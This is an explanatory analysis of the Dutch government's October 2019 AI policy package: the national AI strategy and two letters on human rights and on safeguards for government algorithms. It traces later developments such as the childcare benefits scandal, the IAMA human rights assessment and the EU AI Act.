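# Public values, human rights and trustworthy AI in the Dutch AI policy package of October 2019

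## What did the Dutch cabinet publish on 8 October 2019, and who was responsible for what?

On 8 October 2019 the Dutch cabinet sent the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a package of three documents on how the Netherlands should develop, use and control artificial intelligence (AI). One is a national AI strategy of about sixty pages, most of it on business, research and skills. The other two are policy letters, one on AI and human rights and one on the risks of data analysis by public bodies. In April 2020 three members of the cabinet confirmed in a joint letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen* (2020), that these documents contained the cabinet's AI policy.

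The package came more than four years before the European Union adopted the AI Act, its binding regulation on AI. In 2019 Dutch ministers had general laws, mainly on data protection and equal treatment, and the voluntary ethics guidelines that a European expert group had published that April.

### The documents and their signatories

The Tweede Kamer filed the papers as nos. 640, 641 and 642 of dossier 26 643 and titled each letter after the office of its sender. Mona Keijzer, State Secretary (junior minister) for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, presented the Government of the Netherlands' *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (the Action Plan). Her cover letter is no. 640, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), and seven other members of the cabinet supported it.

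Interior Minister Kajsa Ollongren signed no. 642, the policy letter on AI, public values and human rights (the "human rights letter"), which the Tweede Kamer printed as *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019). She also sent it on behalf of four colleagues, including Keijzer and Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection. Dekker wrote no. 641, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2019) (the "safeguards letter"), for himself and the State Secretary for the Interior. He attached non-binding guidelines for public bodies that use algorithms.

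The two policy letters are easy to confuse because they share a date and refer to each other. Ollongren's letter surveyed how AI affects people's rights when companies or public bodies use it. Dekker's letter covered only government use and proposed safeguards that might later become law. It left out companies because many operate across borders and the cabinet thought European rules would suit them better.

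All three senders explained the division of labour in almost identical paragraphs. The Action Plan sets out the overall approach and discusses public values only briefly. The cabinet discussed AI's effects on those values in a separate letter because those effects are complex and potentially significant, and it addressed the risks of data analysis by government in another letter.

### The Action Plan's three tracks

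Keijzer's plan has one main aim: the Netherlands should profit from AI's social and economic opportunities while protecting the public interests at stake. The Action Plan divides this into eleven objectives on three tracks. Track 1 is about seizing the opportunities, largely through partnerships between government and business. Track 2 covers what AI development needs, such as research, training, usable data and fast networks. Track 3, "Strengthening the foundations", has four goals:

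- public values and human rights remain protected;
- everyone can trust the way AI is used;
- markets are open and competitive and protect consumers well;
- citizens, businesses and government remain safe.

The Action Plan's rights goal takes up two pages and has seven actions. Five are studies or explorations, for instance of facial recognition and of certificates for AI in the administration of justice. Another is a letter on privacy that Dekker had already sent in June 2019. The only new facility was the "transparency lab", where public bodies could get help explaining their algorithms. The cabinet openly acknowledged that the substance was elsewhere, and the Action Plan leaves out most of Dutch policy on AI and rights.

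On markets, the cabinet wanted a European regulator that could impose obligations in advance on large "gatekeeper" platforms. Research into AI's effects on national security was already under way. On liability for damage, which falls under the trust goal, the cabinet noted that cases often cross borders and waited for two European Commission expert groups instead of making its own choice.

### Public values and their basis in human rights

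"Public values" is a common term in Dutch policy for the values that a society holds essential, and its scope can be broad. In an earlier reply to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Ollongren (2018) listed security, consumer protection and "ethics" alongside privacy and the ban on discrimination. In the October 2019 package, Ollongren dealt only with public values that rest on human rights, from non-discrimination to a fair trial, while consumer protection and security became separate goals in track 3.

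The Action Plan states that human rights "express the public values that we consider essential". These rights are laid down in the Dutch Constitution and in treaties, which gives the values a legal test that a word like "ethics" lacks. A government that restricts a fundamental right by using AI needs a clear and verifiable legal basis. The restriction must serve a legitimate and proportionate purpose, and the law must guard against arbitrary use and offer adequate legal protection.

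Ollongren started from the same point and defined human-centred AI as AI that puts respect for public values grounded in human rights first in its purpose, design and use. Not every use of AI called for government action, and the human rights letter concentrates on uses with a clear impact on people or on society as a whole. Rights also do not settle every conflict. Ollongren named two hard cases, privacy against security and privacy against fraud prevention, and asked for a careful and open weighing of interests in each. The letter does not rank those interests.

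### What led to the package

The Action Plan and the two letters have different origins, which goes some way to explaining their difference in tone.

The Action Plan grew out of concern about competitiveness. Lazo, Bodea and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of AI Strategies in Finland, Sweden and The Netherlands*, traced it to AINED, an informal consortium that in October 2018 urged the country to secure its international position in AI. The Ministry of Economic Affairs then took the lead and set up a task force. In December 2018 the European Commission published a coordinated plan that called on member states to write national AI plans, which many countries already had. Keijzer's plan was the Dutch response. Its summary stresses that the Netherlands must "accelerate" if it wants to be at the forefront.

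The human rights letter grew out of a motion that the Senate adopted in September 2014, asking whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation. The question went to the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies the social effects of technology. In 2017 the institute answered that a committee alone would not improve the protection of public values, and recommended a clearer vision and stronger political coordination. In a second report, for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, it warned that legal and ethical systems were often unprepared for the new technologies. It also suggested studying two new rights: a right not to be secretly and structurally watched or influenced, and a right to meaningful human contact.

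The cabinet was not convinced at first. In March 2018 Ollongren replied that existing human rights law was worded broadly enough to cover the digital world, and that the right to privacy already included protection against secret surveillance. She saw little sense in changing the law without further research, which the Interior Ministry had by then commissioned from Utrecht University.

The result was *Algoritmes en grondrechten* ("Algorithms and fundamental rights"; Gerards, Nehmelman and Vetzo, 2018), a legal quick scan of big data, the Internet of Things and AI. Vetzo and Gerards (2019) later wrote in *Algoritme-gedreven technologieën en grondrechten* that no systematic Dutch legal study had previously looked beyond privacy and data protection. The Utrecht team therefore examined four clusters of rights, covering privacy, freedom, equal treatment and legal procedure. They hesitated to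 rank the problems because the clusters overlap and the technology keeps changing, but two stood out: algorithmic bias, which threatened equal treatment, and opacity, which threatened procedural rights because people can hardly contest a decision whose grounds they cannot see.

In the cabinet's response of 28 March 2019, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019), no. 601 in the same dossier, Ollongren accepted that the study had convincingly shown new and far-reaching problems. She wrote that legislation would have to address them where necessary, and that the ministry was working on a policy vision on AI and public values, which became the human rights letter. In October, Dekker went further and wrote in the safeguards letter that existing rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, were not specific enough to contain the risks of algorithmic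 data analysis. In nineteen months, the cabinet had gone from trusting the existing legal framework to announcing additions to it.

Dekker's letter goes back to a 2016 report on big data by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the cabinet on long-term questions. The previous cabinet responded by promising to examine whether it could strengthen the safeguards around government data analysis, and in May 2018 Dekker promised parliament a letter on possible legal safeguards.

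Members of the Tweede Kamer also pressed for action. Ollongren considered that the human rights letter sufficiently met a June 2018 motion on digitalisation and public values. In May and June 2019 the house adopted two more motions, asking among other things for guidelines on algorithms and a study of their supervision. One member, Middendorp, warned of discrimination, dehumanisation and shrinking freedom of choice in an initiative note on human control of algorithms. Ollongren said she had met these later requests only in part.

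### What counted as AI

The package contains two slightly different definitions of AI. Keijzer's plan borrows the European Commission's description of AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and that act, "with some degree of autonomy", to reach specific goals. Ollongren's human rights letter adapts an earlier version of this description, defining an AI system as one that analyses its environment, interprets the data it has collected and works out which action will best achieve its goal. Unlike the plan's definition, the letter's mentions data but not autonomy. The annex to the letter counts as AI both rule-based systems, which follow rules that people wrote beforehand, and machine learning, in which the system derives rules from patterns in data.

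Ollongren then distinguished narrow AI, built for a single task such as recognising images or speech, from artificial general intelligence, which could carry out tasks of any kind. General systems that think and reason for themselves existed "only in theory", and experts disagreed widely about whether and when anyone would build one. The letter therefore covers only narrow AI, with Siri, Netflix recommendations and medical image analysis as its examples. That was a reasonable limit for a policy letter in 2019, but it means the risk analysis was written for single-purpose systems and is unlikely to offer guidance on models that handle many kinds of task.

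The boundary matters less for government algorithms, because Dekker's safeguards letter is about data analysis using algorithms, not AI specifically. An algorithm can be as simple as a decision tree, and the cabinet pointed out in the joint letter of April 2020 that some risks arise with every type, for example when someone enters wrong information.

### Who answered for what

AI affects the work of every ministry, so the cabinet divided the responsibility. The human rights letter and the safeguards letter together give this division, shown below. "Verifiability" (*toetsbaarheid*) here means that a supervisor or court can reproduce and test an outcome.

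| Member of the cabinet | Responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| Minister of the Interior (Ollongren) | Coordinating policy on AI and fundamental rights |
| Minister for Legal Protection (Dekker) | Transparency, verifiability and legal protection in general; specifically, administrative law, data protection law and the legal system |
| State Secretary for the Interior | The same three subjects in public administration |
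| State Secretary for Economic Affairs (Keijzer) | The same three subjects in business and consumer protection |
| Every minister and state secretary | AI policy in their own field |

Ollongren coordinated the policy but had no authority over her colleagues, who each remained responsible for protecting fundamental rights in their own field, including any legislation this required. For example, if the benefits agency UWV used an algorithm to select claimants for fraud checks, Ollongren would deal with the risk of discrimination as coordinator, Dekker with the data protection rules, the State Secretary for the Interior with openness in public administration, and the Minister of Social Affairs with benefits policy. None of the letters made one person answerable for the outcome as a whole.

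Ollongren acknowledged in the human rights letter that policy initiatives sometimes overlapped and sometimes left the subject fragmented. She promised that within a year the Interior Ministry would set up a platform where public bodies could share knowledge and align their policies. The platform started in January 2020, but it was for consultation and had no stated power to make decisions. Each ministry monitored its own actions, and progress reports were to go to parliament through the yearly update of the wider Dutch Digitalisation Strategy.

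Lazo and colleagues interpret the shared responsibility as a sign of how many policy areas AI had already entered. Their interviewees were more critical of the pace, saying that the Netherlands first focused on building consensus and aligning ministries, whereas Finland set out to lead and provided money for it. These are opinions from interviews, but they are consistent with the table above.

### The money

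The Action Plan's financial annex has no budget line for track 3. The Dutch original, the Government of the Netherlands' *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie*, puts basic state funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year. (The English translation mistakenly lists the €45 million as a part of itself.) Of this, €15 million helped companies take part in European technology programmes. Another €11 million came from Economic Affairs for applied research, public-private projects and regional development agencies, and €10 million came from Defence for security research. Education and the national research council NWO provided €4 million. The remaining €5 million came from all other ministries combined, including Interior and Justice, which were responsible for the policy letters.

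One track 3 action does have a stated budget, a €2.3 million NWO call for research into explainable, socially aware and responsible AI. It is unclear which ministry initiated the call, because the Dutch text credits Economic Affairs and the English text credits Interior.

The cabinet may still have spent money on rights and trust despite the missing line. The annex covers research and innovation, and ministries could pay for a study or a transparency lab from their ordinary budgets. Supervision had also been funded separately in March 2018, when Ollongren announced that the budget of the Dutch Data Protection Authority would rise by €7 million in two steps, nearly doubling it. But parliament could not tell from the package what protecting public values would cost or which ministry would pay.

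## Which rights did the package protect, and how did it deal with discrimination?

Ollongren focused the human rights letter on six values: non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, human dignity, personal autonomy and the right to a fair trial. For each value, her ministry (Ministerie van BZK, 2019) listed existing policy and the main risks identified in the research literature. Discrimination later received the most attention, both in parliament and in the tools the ministry developed.

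### Privacy, expression, dignity, autonomy and fair trial

AI systems often work better with more data, which gives organisations a reason to collect as much as they can. AI systems can also infer sensitive facts from harmless ones. The safeguards letter, sent by Dekker as Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2019), cites a study in which researchers combined Facebook "likes" with a small survey and correctly guessed the sexual orientation of male users in 88% of cases. To address these privacy risks, the cabinet relied on data protection law, guides to building privacy into systems from the start, and research into AI that needs less data.

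Freedom of expression includes access to information. Personalised news and search results could narrow what people see, but Ollongren considered this risk small for the time being because research had found no large negative effect in the Netherlands, where people still used varied news sources. The cabinet ran media literacy campaigns. Inaccurate filters could also delete lawful posts. Ollongren wrote that software alone could not judge terrorist or discriminatory material because so much depends on context. The cabinet kept its existing procedure for taking down illegal content.

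The concern about dignity was that machines would replace human contact. Ollongren asked whether people should always know if they are talking to a chatbot, and how far job applicants have a right to deal with a person, but she did not answer either question. Government services were not to become exclusively digital, and the cabinet had asked the WRR for advice on contact between citizens and companies.

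The risk to autonomy is that a system steers people's choices without their noticing. Ollongren wrote that the government was not using AI to influence behaviour. Her evidence was a scan by the research organisation TNO, which supports only the weaker claim that almost all the government applications examined were for prediction. Companies were increasingly using AI to influence behaviour, and the cabinet planned to study the effects.

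The risk to a fair trial is opacity, which the Utrecht team had singled out and which can come from an algorithm's complexity or a supplier's secrecy. On this risk, Ollongren mostly pointed to other work, including the Dutch guidelines, the transparency lab and a planned code for good digital government. The justice ministry allowed experiments with AI in the courts only in small steps and, for the time being, not in pending cases.

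Most of this was research, advice or public information. The letter introduced no new right and no new prohibition.

### When the government may limit a right

For its own use of AI, the Government of the Netherlands set a stricter test in the Action Plan's conditions for limiting a fundamental right. Suppose a municipality wants a model to choose which welfare claimants to investigate. The conditions would then work out as follows:

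- **Clear legal basis:** a law has to allow this use of people's data, in terms clear enough for a court to review.
- **Legitimate aim:** preventing benefit fraud would normally qualify.
- **Proportionality:** the benefit has to justify the intrusion, which is difficult to show if the model performs little better than random checks.
- **Safeguards against arbitrary use:** officials cannot be free to run the model on whichever neighbourhood they like.
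- **Legal protection:** claimants need a realistic way to challenge what happens to them.

These conditions are close to the test that European human rights law applies to any interference with private life, and are not specific to AI. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the fraud detection system SyRI on similar grounds. The Action Plan leaves a practical gap, however, because it does not require a written assessment of these conditions before an algorithm goes into use.

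### Three sources of discrimination

Ollongren described discrimination as unequal treatment of equal cases, which is especially problematic when it disadvantages one person or group without good justification. She identified three ways AI can cause it.

One source of discrimination is biased data. If a company trains a recruitment algorithm on records in which far more men than women were promoted, the algorithm may rate women as less suitable. A second source is biased design, where experts build their own prejudices into the algorithm or the choice of variables, often without realising it. The third is classification error. A system that sorts people applies patterns found in groups to individuals, so it will always put some people in the wrong category. Ollongren gave the example of a credit model, which may approve someone who cannot repay or refuse someone who can.

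The letter does not explain when an error becomes discrimination. That depends largely on who the errors affect. In the following invented example, a bank's model assesses 9,000 people who would all repay their loans.

| Group | Creditworthy applicants | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7,200 | 360 | 5% |
| B | 1,800 | 270 | 15% |
| Total | 9,000 | 630 | 7% |

The overall rate of 7% is close to group A's because A is four times as large as group B. It does not show that creditworthy people in group B are three times as likely to be wrongly refused, or that they make up 20% of the applicants but 43% of the mistakes. A bank that watched only the overall rate could believe it was making progress while the gap grew. If it corrected 90 of the wrongful refusals in group A, the overall rate would fall to 6%, but group B's rate would still be 15%.

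The gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the bank is breaking the law. To find the gap, the bank has to know who belongs to which group.

Both ministers pointed out that people are prejudiced too. Ollongren worried that AI could copy human prejudice and automate it. Dekker was more hopeful and thought that data analysis could also expose prejudice and make decisions more objective. In an example from the Action Plan, the labour inspectorate was going to use an algorithm to check every job advertisement from 2018 for age discrimination.

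### Using sensitive data to correct bias

A model can discriminate even when its developer leaves out sensitive characteristics. Dekker used a study of professors' salaries to show why. A model predicts salaries from rank, education and years of service, but not sex. Because women on average hold lower ranks, rank carries information about sex, and the predictions can put women at a disadvantage. In the study itself the effect was limited, because women's education partly offset it. A postcode can similarly reveal something about ethnicity.

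To correct such a link, developers may need the characteristic they left out. But EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion and health as special categories of personal data and forbids processing them unless an exception applies. Dekker therefore suggested a new exception in Dutch law that would let public bodies use such data when developing a model and, if necessary, when checking and correcting it, but only as far as they needed it to counter discriminatory effects. He cited an experiment in which researchers corrected such effects by using sensitive data as a control variable.

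This protects equality but can weaken privacy, because someone has to collect or infer the sensitive data, and the resulting records can leak or be used for other purposes. Dekker limited what the data could be used for but did not yet set rules for access, security or deletion. In June 2021 the Nederlandse kabinet (2021) turned his suggestion into a promise to create a legal basis "under strict conditions".

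Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The rule is broader than Dekker's proposal in that it covers companies as well as government, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

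### Amnesty's objections and the cabinet's reply

Amnesty International made the most direct criticism of the human rights letter a week before parliament discussed it. In *Reactie Amnesty Brief regering AI, publieke waarden en mensenrechten* (2019), a letter to members of the Tweede Kamer dated 28 November, it welcomed the cabinet's intentions but found important steps missing.

Ollongren had looked for discrimination in the data, the algorithm and the error margins. Amnesty argued that she had overlooked procurement, decision-making and audits. It cited a United Nations expert's finding that governments disproportionately use AI for decisions about poor people. A technically sound model can still contribute to unequal treatment if officials use it only on welfare claimants. Amnesty wanted diverse teams to help decide whether to buy and use AI.

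It also considered the cabinet's remedies of public dialogue, self-regulation and international negotiation insufficient. Instead, it proposed a binding human rights assessment before organisations procure, design, develop or use AI, repeated while the system is in use. The requirement would also apply to companies, including the largest technology firms.

Amnesty's list of remedies left out the planned study of supervision, the design principles and the legal safeguards Dekker had proposed in his letter. But Amnesty was right that nothing in the package required organisations to assess the effects on human rights as a whole. The cabinet was cautious about this. Ollongren had written that it was too early to judge whether standards and audits were effective and desirable, "let alone" to make them compulsory.

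Three members of parliament attended the debate on 4 December. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), Kees Verhoeven of the liberal party D66 praised the six values as a major step forward but doubted that existing laws covered every use of the technology. Nevin Özütok of the green party GroenLinks put Amnesty's proposal to Raymond Knops, then Interior Minister. Knops, who had not seen Amnesty's letter, replied that data protection law already required a privacy impact assessment whenever AI used personal data, which in effect filled this role.

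That was too broad, because the assessment is compulsory only for processing likely to pose a high risk, as the cabinet's own overview of June 2021 states. It covers risks beyond privacy, such as discrimination, but does not apply to systems that use no personal data.

Knops promised a written answer, and on 13 March 2020 the Nederlandse kabinet (2020) moved closer to Amnesty's position. The Interior Ministry was exploring a human rights impact assessment for public bodies, and the cabinet might later encourage companies to use it. In its reply, the cabinet did not say whether the assessment would be binding. In April, Amnesty International (2020) repeated its demand to a parliamentary committee and called for an algorithm watchdog, a broad duty of transparency and an end to self-learning algorithms in government tasks.

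### The childcare benefits scandal as a test

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over many years, stopped their benefits and demanded large repayments. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the Tax Administration had processed applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, including as an indicator in a model that selected applications for extra checks. That December a parliamentary inquiry found, in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

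The two policy letters of October 2019 and the Action Plan's chapter on rights do not mention the affair. Dekker named the Tax Administration only as one of the bodies the cabinet would consult about the Dutch guidelines. The findings on nationality came later, so the ministers could not have cited them. But in 2017 the National Ombudsman had already criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, which would have been an obvious case to discuss in letters about government data analysis and fair procedure.

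The scandal fits the package's analysis only in part. Using nationality to predict risk is a clear case of Ollongren's second source, a biased choice of variables. But much of the harm came after the model's selection, when officials stopped payments, reclaimed entire sums over small mistakes and gave parents little chance to defend themselves. Amnesty had found this kind of decision-making missing from the human rights letter. Dekker's proposal on sensitive data would also have made little difference, because nationality is not a special category of data and the Tax Administration needed no new exception to examine how its own indicator affected people.

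After the inquiry, the cabinet had to be more specific. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021) concerns a model that Rotterdam used to select welfare claimants for review. Knops, by then State Secretary for the Interior, explained that a risk model may use nationality or ethnicity only if the distinction is objectively justified and proportionate. Public bodies were checking their models and would remove data that resulted from improper use.

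Rotterdam's model left out nationality but included how well people spoke Dutch, which the city's audit office had flagged as a possible indirect sign of origin. Knops agreed that such variables could cause bias and were harder to recognise than direct ones. But he would not stop the project, because municipalities were responsible for obeying the law. He also admitted that he had no overview of the algorithms they used.

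### From design principles to a human rights assessment

In October 2019 Ollongren called existing ideas about human-centred AI too abstract for developers. Her ministry would work out in concrete cases how to turn rights into design principles, "starting with non-discrimination", and offer these principles to government and business.

It kept this promise in January 2021, when it completed a handbook on non-discrimination in AI systems. The handbook translates the main legal rules into design principles and gives examples of direct and indirect discrimination. It is meant to help developers find and remove discriminatory patterns while they are still building a system. The cabinet sent the handbook to parliament that June and described it mainly as an aid for public bodies.

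The second tool was the human rights impact assessment for algorithms (IAMA, its Dutch abbreviation). Utrecht University developed the 2021 version for the Interior Ministry, and Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) have since published a second version in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*. The original has four sets of questions for a project team, covering why it wants an algorithm, what data and type of algorithm it will use, how it will use the results, and which human rights are at stake. In the last part, the team has to consider whether any interference with a right is suitable, necessary and proportionate. IAMA therefore provides much of the procedure that was missing from the Action Plan's conditions, and its questions about purpose and use also cover some of what Amnesty had found lacking.

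But the assessment was voluntary. In November 2021, Ollongren responded to another member of parliament's request for a compulsory one in the Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording vraag over verplichte mensenrechtentoets bij hoog risico AI-systemen* (2021). She sympathised with the idea but first wanted to see whether existing tools and the coming European rules would offer enough protection.

Members of parliament Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022), in *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, asked the government to require IAMA before any use of algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to publish the results where possible. The Tweede Kamer adopted the motion on 5 April 2022, as the civil society organisation ECNL reported in *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022). That headline was premature, because a motion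 is a request to the government and does not create a legal duty.

A year later Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) noted that public bodies still made little use of IAMA. Her new motion was narrower, covering only new high-risk algorithms in central government. It passed with a large majority, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. Parliament had now voted on two motions, but neither by itself made IAMA compulsory. In December Amnesty International (2023) was still arguing for a compulsory and binding assessment.

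The EU's AI Act imposes a firmer obligation. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private organisations such as providers of public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The second version, *IAMA* (2026), marks the questions that correspond to this article, so an organisation can use it to meet the requirement, although the Act does not require this particular tool.

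IAMA also has a wider reach than Article 27. It is suitable for any algorithm that has direct legal consequences for people or affects how the government classifies them, including those for which Article 27 requires no assessment because the AI Act does not count them as high-risk or does not cover them.

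## How did the package use the EU's ethics guidelines, and what did it ask of companies?

The cabinet asked companies to obey existing law and, beyond that, to regulate themselves. For guidance, it pointed to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the "EU Guidelines"), which a European expert group had published six months before the package. It treated new binding rules for business as a fallback and expected them to come from the EU.

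### What the EU Guidelines contain

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, including three from the Netherlands. The group published the voluntary EU Guidelines on 8 April 2019.

The EU Guidelines call AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is a separate condition because a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. The Guidelines give guidance only on ethics and robustness. They assume that developers obey the law, and they do not explain what it requires.

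The experts derived four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. The principles can conflict. Predictive policing, for example, may reduce crime but also puts people under surveillance. The experts did not rank the principles. They asked developers to reason through such trade-offs and record them.

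They then turned the principles into seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed choices about a system and intervene when it goes wrong.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system withstands errors and attacks, and has a fallback plan.
- **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and check the quality of their data sets.
- **Transparency:** others can trace and understand decisions, and people know when they are dealing with AI.
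- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers counter unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve the people it affects.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

The group added a long list of questions for development teams. One of the first was whether the team had assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights, if it could harm those rights. Amnesty International later wanted such an assessment to be binding.

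The list was a draft. From June to December 2019, organisations could test it in practice and tell the Commission what was missing or unworkable.

### The Dutch assessment of May 2019

The cabinet gave parliament its opinion of the guidelines in the Dutch government's *Fiche* (2019), a standard assessment of new Commission plans. It supported all seven requirements and welcomed the ideas of involving citizens and making design teams more diverse. But it found many terms too vague and wanted the final text to name existing rights such as privacy and freedom of expression.

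The Dutch government objected mainly to the Commission's wish that developers deal with bias and errors in a data set before using it to train a system. It replied that nobody can remove all bias and that such a rule could seriously hold back AI development. It preferred to judge sector by sector whether the consequences of using an algorithm made flaws in the data unacceptable. This is reasonable, since a skewed data set does less harm in film recommendations than in recruitment. But the government did not explain who would decide that a flaw was unacceptable, or by what standard.

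The assessment also mentions that developers may need sensitive personal data to detect bias. In May the cabinet wanted to find a way to allow this within existing law, but by October Dekker was proposing a new legal exception.

### What the three documents did with them

The Action Plan listed the seven requirements in a footnote and shortened the sixth to "ecological well-being", which leaves out society and democracy. It left the market to work out and apply the requirements "in the first instance". The cabinet promised to work with the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of government, business and research institutions, to get as many Dutch companies and public bodies as possible to join the pilot. It set no target number, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success. One Dutch company had already signed up.

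Ollongren was more critical, and found existing concepts of human-centred AI too abstract for developers. In the human rights letter, she told the Tweede Kamer that the cabinet would follow the pilot and other developments to see whether companies needed further rules.

Dekker cited the EU Guidelines only in a footnote to the safeguards letter to the Tweede Kamer, where he wrote that they supported his approach of general legislation with extra rules for particular sectors where necessary. This overstates the experts' position. They had written that the need for an additional sectoral approach should be explored, and they were discussing ethical guidance, not legislation.

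None of the three documents compares Dutch policy with the requirements one by one. The result of such a comparison is as follows.

| Requirement | Measures for government | Measures for companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Services not exclusively digital; planned information on the right to human intervention | Planned study of AI that influences behaviour |
| Technical robustness and safety | Dutch guidelines on validation | Technical standards, still in development |
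| Privacy and data governance | Existing data protection law | The same law; a study of facial recognition |
| Transparency | Dutch guidelines, transparency lab, planned legal duty to inform the public | Existing duties to inform people; new EU rules on rankings and personalised prices |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Design principles; planned exception for sensitive data | The same design principles, for voluntary use |
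| Societal and environmental well-being | Media literacy campaigns for the public | No measure on AI's environmental impact |
| Accountability | Dutch guidelines on audits; study of supervisors | Voluntary audits and labels; liability left to the EU |

Transparency received the most concrete measures, followed by non-discrimination, and most of the measures for both applied to government. Robustness depended largely on standards that did not yet exist. In May the cabinet had welcomed diverse design teams, but neither track 3 nor the human rights letter includes a measure to bring them about. The closest thing to one was a European working group on AI and gender, which the Netherlands chaired.

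Environmental well-being received the least attention. The Action Plan presents AI as useful for the energy transition, but track 3 does not discuss how much energy AI itself uses.

### What companies had to do, and what they were only expected to do

Companies already had some obligations. Under data protection law, a company that makes fully automated decisions based on profiling has to tell people so and give them useful information about the logic behind those decisions. Under consumer law, a seller remains responsible for its product when it uses AI, including for any expectations the algorithm creates. EU legislators were adding requirements that online platforms and search engines tell businesses which main factors determine their ranking, and that sellers tell consumers when they have set a personalised price automatically.

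The strictest example in the Action Plan is from finance, where firms that trade with algorithms must review and validate them every year, and a person must be able to switch off one that malfunctions. The Government of the Netherlands thought other sectors might also need additional rules on transparency or explainability, but did not name any.

The cabinet wanted outsiders to be able to check how a company had used AI that had legal consequences or a large impact on people. Companies could choose how to make this possible. They could describe who had built the system and who was responsible for errors, or publish the code and training data, although that might reveal trade secrets or personal data. They could also explain individual outcomes. For instance, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher.

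Beyond obeying the law, Ollongren expected companies to follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A company that designs or buys an AI system should look for possible harm to human rights and prevent or repair it. This is close to what Amnesty wanted, but the human rights letter to the Tweede Kamer mentions no check on whether companies do this and no penalty if they do not.

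Ollongren saw self-regulation as a way to put the principles into practice. Her main Dutch example was the Ethical Code for AI of Nederland ICT, a trade association of about 600 technology companies. Its principles include protecting public values and being open about how AI is used and how it works. Both the cabinet and Ollongren said the code was based on the EU Guidelines. Nederland ICT presented it in March 2019, before the experts published the final Guidelines, so it must have relied on their draft of December 2018.

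The cabinet also welcomed private audits and quality labels for responsible AI. Several organisations were developing labels. To avoid confusing buyers, the cabinet wanted uniform requirements, preferably international standards that reflected European values. The Dutch standards institute NEN was contributing to this work.

If companies did too little, the cabinet could "consider" further regulation, but it set no deadline and did not define "too little". The Ministry of Economic Affairs planned to study which algorithms companies used in various sectors and how they managed the risks. That study could at least have provided the evidence for judging whether companies had done enough.

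### Why the cabinet held back

One reason was Dekker's point that companies operating across borders need European rules. This is a good argument against a separate Dutch law, but it does not explain why the cabinet was not already pressing for a European one. In competition policy, the cabinet was already calling for a European regulator of gatekeeper platforms, but the human rights letter contains no comparable request for AI and human rights.

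The cabinet also hoped that the European approach to ethics would win people's trust and give European AI companies an advantage over American and Chinese competitors. Ollongren thought that human-centred AI could become an important export, like Dutch wind and solar technology. But customers can only favour trustworthy AI if they can recognise it, and the labels and standards for that were not ready.

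That was the third reason, and Ollongren used it to argue against making audits and standards compulsory yet. Her argument was probably sound in 2019, but it would have been more convincing with a date for revisiting the decision.

### Objections in parliament

On 12 March 2020 eight members of parliament debated the Action Plan with Keijzer. They spent much of the debate on research funding, but several questioned her reliance on companies. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks complained that Keijzer left one digital subject after another to business. Kees Verhoeven of D66 asked what words like "fairness" and "explainability" meant in practice, given that a supermarket had until recently used facial recognition cameras.

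William Moorlag of the Labour Party wanted AI systems checked before companies sold them. He pointed out that even an ordinary telephone plug carries a CE mark, which shows that it meets European safety rules, and suggested certifying some kinds of AI too. He thought companies might welcome the certainty. Mustafa Amhaouch of the Christian Democrats, who had worked for a software company, was wary of adding too many labels and wanted to start with the values of the people who write the programs. But he agreed that an "algorithm watchdog", which his party and D66 had already proposed, could play a role.

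Dennis Wiersma of the liberal party VVD, by contrast, warned against talking only about supervision. He said that if Dutch knowledge and companies fell into American or Chinese hands, the country would be able to do nothing but supervise. The independent member Wybren van Haga thought privacy law was already obstructing research.

Keijzer rejected a single watchdog because AI is used in every sector, so one body would need expertise in all of them and would become enormous. Existing supervisors could apply existing law, and the ban on discrimination applied both online and offline. If someone complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about an algorithm, the institute would have to study it.

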